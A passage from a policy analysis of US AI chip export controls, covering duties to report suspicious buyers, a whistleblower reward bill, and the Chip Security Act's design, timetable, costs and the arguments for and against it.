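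### Competition, trade secrets and foreign law

Sellers could warn one another directly, which would be faster than going through BIS. But if competitors exchanged lists of suspicious buyers, they would learn about each other's customers and sales, and a rejected customer could accuse them of organizing a boycott. American banks have legal protection for sharing suspicions of money laundering with one another, and chip sellers would probably need similar protection.

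Sending the reports only to BIS avoids most of this problem. BIS could give sellers the buyer's name and ask them to hold orders, without revealing who reported the buyer or the price and size of the order. Each seller would still make its own decision. Nvidia, the largest designer, may accept such a duty. Huang told senators that the company was "firmly committed to sharing information" with the government, though he did not commit to reporting refused orders.

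Foreign law is a more serious obstacle. A report includes directors' names and may include bank details, both of which are personal data under European privacy law. A German reseller can't necessarily send them to an American agency just because American law requires it. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval. A forwarder with offices in Los Angeles and Shanghai might therefore be unable to comply with both American and Chinese law.

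Allied governments could reduce the conflict by receiving reports from their own companies and passing on the relevant ones. Malaysia already requires advance notice of exports of American AI chips, so it has an authority that could do this. Sellers could also require buyers to consent to such reports in their contracts. Neither approach would resolve the conflict with Chinese law, but much of the evidence of diversion through Malaysia or the Philippines is held outside China.

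### Sellers who take part in the diversion

A company that profits from a diversion won't report it. Other companies might, which is a good reason to require reports from freight forwarders and data centers as well as sellers. The duty would also make it easier to punish a dishonest seller. Even if prosecutors couldn't prove that the seller knew where the chips were going, they could charge it with failing to report an order that its own staff had flagged. But they would first have to find out about the order, and often only an employee could tell them.

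Congress has considered paying such employees. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026) would reward people who report export-control violations. If their information led to a fine, they could receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. On a fine of $252 million, the amount Applied Materials agreed to pay in February, the reward would be about $25 million to $76 million.

The bill has broad support. Representatives Tom Kean and Julie Johnson announced a House version in December 2025 (Office of Rep. Tom Kean, Jr.'s *Kean, Johnson Introduce Bill to Protect American AI Chips* (2025)), and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 1 on April 22, 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives (2026)). The Senate passed its own bill unanimously in May (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026)).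 That bill was pending in the House as of June 11, when whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) argued that rewards for whistleblowers had worked in other areas of enforcement. The law firm that published the article represents whistleblowers and would benefit from the program.

Under the Senate bill, the Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a tip was credible and, if so, open an investigation. It would have to update the whistleblower at least every 90 days, though it could leave out anything that might compromise the case. People could report anonymously, including through a lawyer, but might have to identify themselves to collect a reward. An employee who lost a job for reporting could sue to get it back, with double back pay and legal costs. To discourage false claims, the bill would limit rewards to information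 submitted under penalty of perjury, and people who repeatedly submit tips that aren't credible could lose the right to report.

The people most likely to notice a diversion might have to wait for a reward. The bill generally excludes information that someone obtained while working for an "entity that conducts compliance or internal audits" for the violator. This exclusion clearly covers outside auditors and may cover a company's own compliance staff. They could still qualify 120 days after reporting the problem to their supervisor or a senior compliance or legal officer, but servers can reach China within days. An employee could qualify sooner if they had good reason to believe that the company was obstructing an investigation, for example by showing replicas to inspectors.

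Rewards could also conflict with a reporting duty. The bill pays only for information that the government doesn't already have from another source, so an employee couldn't claim a reward for facts the company had already reported. Employees would have a reason to go to BIS before telling their own compliance department, although the bill also protects those who report internally from retaliation.

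Because the reward is a share of the fine collected, it works best against companies that can pay. An employee who reports an established server maker could receive a large award, while someone who exposes a shell company with no assets might get nothing. Under the bill, the program should also reward information that leads the government to seize property, but the award formula includes only fines. If a tip led agents to seize 200 servers but the government collected no fine, the informant might receive nothing. Congress could correct this by also basing awards on the value of seized goods.

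A new fund would receive fines from cases that began with a tip, and could pay for rewards and for reviewing and investigating further tips. Until the first fines arrived, BIS would have to cover the program's costs from its existing budget while meeting the 60-day deadline.

Foreigners could claim rewards too, which matters because much of the diversion happens abroad. A warehouse worker in Malaysia could qualify by reporting colleagues he saw moving serial-number stickers. The bill's protection against retaliation would probably help him little, since he would have to sue in an American court and his employer might have no assets in the United States. Reporting anonymously through a lawyer would be safer, at least until he claimed the money.

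## The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require AI chips sent abroad to have a chip security mechanism, meaning any technical or physical way of checking whether someone has diverted them. Existing export law mostly governs the sale, so BIS usually learns what happened to a chip afterwards only from an inspection, a tip or a criminal case. On December 8, 2026, congressional negotiators released a defense bill that contains a version of the Act, but the bill was not yet law as of December 9.

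### From a separate bill to the defense bill

In May 2025, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act*, which would require every exported AI chip to have a way to verify its location. The bill had cosponsors from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

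Because many bills get no further than a committee vote, supporters tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga drafted another version, dated June 28, as an amendment to the House defense bill. In July, the Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news item on the senator's website, reported that the Senate's defense bill would include the Act.

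*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the chip measures gained momentum after revelations about Jensen Huang's relationship with Megaspeed's former head. On December 3, the day Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee, its chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to attach the measures to the defense bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

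The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) says the negotiated bill is based on the committee's June text and the bill the House passed on July 22. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that the House Rules Committee was due to consider the bill on December 9, before final votes in both chambers. The bill also contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

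Shepardson and Freifeld say only that the December text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the June amendment, sets out such requirements in detail. Negotiators may have changed any of its clauses, so it is a guide to the Act's design but does not reliably show what Congress will enact.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

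The 2025 bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. The March 2026 text extended the deadline to a year and replaced the location requirement with one for a mechanism that allowed "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March wording, under which Commerce would have had to require such a mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable".

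The June amendment kept the one-year deadline but replaced that phrase. Commerce would have to require mechanisms only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in the report it sends to Congress beforehand. If Commerce recommended nothing stricter than a yearly audit for most buyers, its rule would not need to go further.

| Subject | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
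| Deadline for requiring mechanisms | 180 days | One year |
| What the mechanism must verify | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Mandatory for holders of a license or other authorization | Optional, since the final rule "may include" them |
| Who must supply information for BIS's record of chips | Holders of a license or other authorization | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips |
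| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Ways to change how smuggled chips work | Commerce must study them | No specific duty to study them, and no instruction to require a kill switch |
| Foundries | No exemption | Exempt from the mechanism requirement unless they also design the chip |
| Waiver | None | Possible, after notice to Congress |

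The change from location to diversion narrows the Act more than it may seem to. A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or another country that Commerce names. Suppose a data center in Malaysia secretly passes its chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in the same city. The transfer is illegal without a license, but the chips haven't gone to a destination of concern, so under the June amendment the mechanism would not have to detect it. The 2025 bill would have required a license holder who learned of the new user to report it.

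The requirement also mostly doesn't cover remote use. The amendment would have Commerce look for mechanisms that reveal whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the mechanisms it must then require only have to address diversion.

Both versions cover chips and computers classified under 3A090 and 4A090. The June amendment excludes ordinary central processors, chips that mainly route network traffic, and products neither designed nor marketed for data centers. A powerful gaming card would therefore be exempt even if a buyer in China could use it for AI.

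The requirement applies when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip, so an H100 that reached Malaysia in 2024 would not need a mechanism as long as its owner and use stayed the same. Selling it to another Malaysian company would bring it under the Act. Chips inside the United States are exempt, so chips that smugglers buy there, in schemes like Hao Global's, would leave the country without a mechanism unless the designer had already built one into all its products.

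### A possible timetable

Suppose the president signed the bill on December 20, 2026, and it contained the June deadlines:

1. By mid-July 2027, Commerce would report to Congress on which mechanisms it planned to propose, what they would cost and how it would introduce them.
2. By mid-September 2027, it would publish a proposed rule and ask for comments.
3. By December 20, 2027, it would issue the final rule and require the mechanisms.
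4. By December 2028, it would assess whether the mechanisms needed improvement, and it would repeat this every year for three years.
5. If it found an improvement appropriate in the first assessment, it could require it by about December 2030.

The 2025 bill's deadline would have fallen in mid-June 2027, about six months before the June amendment's deadline. If smuggling continued at the rate CNAS estimated for 2024, about 140,000 chips a year, roughly 70,000 chips would reach China in those six months. The rule would stop only some of them, so the delay would let through fewer than 70,000 additional chips.

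Commerce would have about three months between the proposed and final rules, which is a short time for a rule that may affect firms in dozens of countries. The proposal would also have to explain how companies could comply where laws restrict sending data abroad.

Both versions limit the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. A method that matures in 2028, such as recognizing chips by their physical characteristics, could be considered only in the later assessments.

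### Audits, company statements and pings

The June amendment lists three kinds of mechanism by name:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic attestations by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for
- ping-based location verification

Commerce could also accept another method, or a combination of methods, that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. The first two cases don't require any new function in the chip. An attestation here means a company's statement about its chips, not a message signed by a chip.

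A company headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiary, could make these statements if it kept continuous and secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. An American cloud company that runs its own data center in Malaysia could probably meet these conditions. A reseller could not meet them because it gives up control of the chips when it delivers the servers. Commerce could also accept statements from a foreign company it considers reliable, but the amendment is unclear about whether that company would have to meet the same conditions.

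Any one of these mechanisms can be enough, but Commerce, not the exporter, decides which to use. It may set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could require pings from new cloud companies in Southeast Asia while accepting written statements from large American ones. This would concentrate the effort where smugglers have operated, though some foreign companies would object that American competitors got easier terms.

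In the case of the invented cloud company in Manila, pings would soon reveal the 512 missing chips, while a yearly audit would give the company months to sell them and prepare replicas. An Act that relied on ordinary audits would repeat a check that apparently failed in the Super Micro case.

Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, which gives owners time to move chips before the auditors arrive. The definition supports this criticism, although Rehman has no legal training and calls the post "not deeply researched". The June amendment still uses the word "periodic", but Commerce could require unannounced visits in its rule.

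### Reporting a diversion

Under the 2025 bill, anyone with a license or other authorization to export a covered chip would have had to report "promptly" to the head of BIS after obtaining credible information that:

- the chip was somewhere other than the place named in the application
- someone had diverted it to a different user
- someone had tampered with it or tried to

This duty would have been mandatory, but only for sales with a license application, which many sales did not need. Without an application, the seller would have had no approved location or user to compare with the actual ones, and probably no duty to report. The clause might therefore not have applied to most of Company-1's purchases in the Super Micro case. It would cover more sales today because the November 2026 rule requires licenses for more countries.

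The June amendment would instead let Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, or when there is evidence of tampering. The duty to report would not depend on credible information that a chip had been diverted, so an unexplained missing reply could be enough. The duty could also apply to sales that need no license. Commerce would ask the public which categories of companies the duty should cover.

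As a result, the June clause could produce far more useful information than the 2025 one, but Commerce could also leave it out of the rule, and then it would produce none. If Commerce did include it, the main difficulty would be false alarms. Companies would get a "reasonable time" to check or repair a mechanism before reporting. If 1 percent of a million chips failed to respond, most of the 10,000 failures might have innocent causes, and owners could fix many of them within a few days. Allowing several months would help smugglers much more than allowing a few days.

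Neither version would require a distributor to report an order it refused before shipping. Congress could separately add a broader reporting duty that covers refused orders.

### The government's record of chips

Both the 2025 bill and the June amendment would allow, but not require, BIS to keep a record of the location and current end user of each covered chip. This record would be less complete than a chain of custody because BIS would not have to include earlier owners, repairs or the destruction of a chip. Investigators might therefore learn where a chip should be without knowing who held it before.

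In 2025, BIS could have demanded information only from companies with a license or other authorization. The Huizenga amendment extends this power to people involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution or export. A freight forwarder might have to disclose a delivery address, and a data-center operator might have to name the tenant whose servers it guards. BIS could then compare their answers with the seller's and notice if the seller had named a different site.

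BIS may also verify the ownership and location of chips that are already abroad, in whatever way it considers appropriate. Its right to demand information about these chips is less clear, because the clause refers to products "being exported", reexported or transferred. A company that sold servers in 2024 might argue that the clause does not let BIS demand information about them.

The amendment applies confidentiality rules from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which generally protect what companies tell BIS from public release. The rules reduce the risk that competitors will obtain a company's customer list through a public-records request, but they don't protect the data from hackers.

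### Limits on what the Act requires

The 2025 bill directed Commerce to study "workload verification", or checking what a chip is computing, and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function, such as a remote shutdown. The June amendment dropped both items and added that the Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would disable a chip outside a permitted area), or any other mechanism that may hinder the chip's performance. The Act also does not direct Commerce to require location verification that needs physical changes to hardware.

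These clauses are weaker than a ban on kill switches. They prevent anyone from reading the Act as an instruction to require kill switches, but they also state that the Act doesn't limit Commerce's other enforcement powers. The department might therefore try to require them under the 2018 law. An outright ban, which Congress could still add, would better reassure foreign customers who worry about remote shutdown.

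The hardware clause favors pings that use a software or firmware update. This makes the rule quicker to introduce but means the Act would do little to make chips' secret keys harder to extract.

A foundry such as TSMC would not have to provide a security mechanism for chips that other companies design. This makes sense because the foundry has little contact with the chips after making them. The exemption refers only to mechanisms, so BIS could apparently still ask the foundry for production records, which could help BIS find out whether a company had left chips out of its reports.

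Commerce could waive any requirement of the Act after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments. It would have to find all three of the following:

- The mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness.
- They are inconsistent with US national security interests.
- Existing export-control powers have not dealt adequately with competition from a sufficient volume of foreign chips that are free of the requirement.

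Commerce might consider a waiver if, for example, buyers in Southeast Asia were turning to Huawei chips to avoid American tracking. It would have to give Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before issuing the waiver. Congress would not have to approve it, and the amendment sets no end date for waivers. A future administration that disliked the Act could therefore suspend much of it, though it would have to defend its numbers publicly or to the committees.

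Breaking the Act or its regulations would count as a violation of the 2018 law, so the existing fines, prison terms and bans on exporting would apply. The amendment does not separately ban tampering with a mechanism, so Commerce would probably need to do so in its rule. Otherwise, prosecutors might have to rely on the false statements that usually accompany tampering.

### What it would mean for each company

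The June amendment sets requirements for the chips and mostly leaves Commerce to decide which company must meet them. The table shows the likely effects.

| Role | Likely effect of the June amendment |
|---|---|
| Chip designer | It would probably have to provide any ping software, because it controls the chip's firmware. |
| Foundry | It would need no mechanism for other companies' designs but might have to supply production records. |
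| Server maker | It could not export a server unless an accepted mechanism covered the chips inside. |
| Distributor or reseller | The same condition would apply to each reexport or foreign transfer, even if the sale needed no license. |
| Broker | BIS could demand information about a sale the broker had helped to arrange. |
| Freight forwarder | BIS could ask where it had delivered the chips, but it would probably not have to monitor them afterwards. |
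| Data-center operator | It might have to admit auditors or let chips answer pings. A trusted American operator might be able to vouch for its own chips instead. |

Small resellers would depend heavily on the chip's designer. A reseller in Singapore can't write firmware for an H100, so it could comply easily only if Nvidia supplied the software or if it could hire an auditor to visit its customers at a reasonable price.

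The bill could make exporting easier for honest companies. The original version expressed the hope that security mechanisms would permit more flexible controls and larger shipments to partner countries. In both versions, Commerce would recommend ways to relax the rules for chips with suitable mechanisms, but it would not have to adopt its recommendations. Companies could pay for tracking for years without getting easier licenses.

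### The cost to the government

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would cost BIS $12 million from 2026 to 2031. BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each. That is $2.4 million a year, or about 1 percent of the agency's fiscal 2026 budget. Congress would have to provide the money in later spending bills.

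The ten employees would write regulations, process license applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The budget office doesn't list keeping a record of every chip among their tasks. The inspection program that CNAS proposed in 2023 would need 33 staff, so BIS would probably need more than ten people to use all its powers.

The estimate also leaves out what the mechanisms would cost companies. Nobody has a right to an export license, so the budget office doesn't count new license conditions as costs that the law imposes on businesses. It does count the duty of unlicensed companies to answer BIS's requests, but it expects them to have the information already and to spend less in total than $214 million a year, the threshold for a costly mandate. Since the Act also covers exports that need no license, some of these companies would have to pay for audits or software as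 well.

### The case for the Act and the objections

Supporters argue that the United States should not export powerful chips without knowing where they end up. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Chairman Brian Mast says exporters need confidence that the chips will not reach the Chinese military. Huizenga says the bill supports the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and benefited from technical help from the administration and feedback from industry. Before the March vote, *Action Alert* (2026), from the advocacy group FDD Action, called the bill critical to national security. American Compass describes a letter asking Congress to keep all three chip measures in the final defense bill.

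The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, says Nvidia staff privately called tracking feasible. But Foster is a cosponsor of the Act and has an interest in showing that it is workable. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

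The association is right that nobody has tested secure pings on most of the world's exported chips. Its claim that tracking might be infeasible is harder to accept after the demonstrations on H100s and Nvidia's announcement that foreign cloud companies will have to use its tracking software. The objection also applies less to the June amendment, which would let Commerce accept audits. Audits are an established and feasible method, although they are easier to cheat than secure pings.

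Some of the expertise on location checks comes from companies that could sell them, such as GeoComply. Auditing firms would also gain customers if Commerce required inspections. Commerce would have to consult private companies when choosing mechanisms, so it should ask them to disclose these interests, and it should test their products independently.

Others object to putting chip rules in the defense bill. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argues for a defense bill that protects American technology without harming the AI chip industry. Attaching the Act to a bill of more than 4,000 pages leaves members of Congress less time to debate it and makes it hard to reject without rejecting the rest. In July, China's government also condemned the plan to include the three chip measures, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

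Rehman thinks the Act is too slow, and suspects that industry pressure led to the longer deadlines. The two texts show that the deadlines were lengthened, but not why. The later version also requires Commerce to consult the public more, which takes time and may prevent mistakes. As Rehman points out, the deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner. It could begin with pings for large foreign cloud companies, many of which may have to install Nvidia's software anyway, while it works out rules for smaller buyers.
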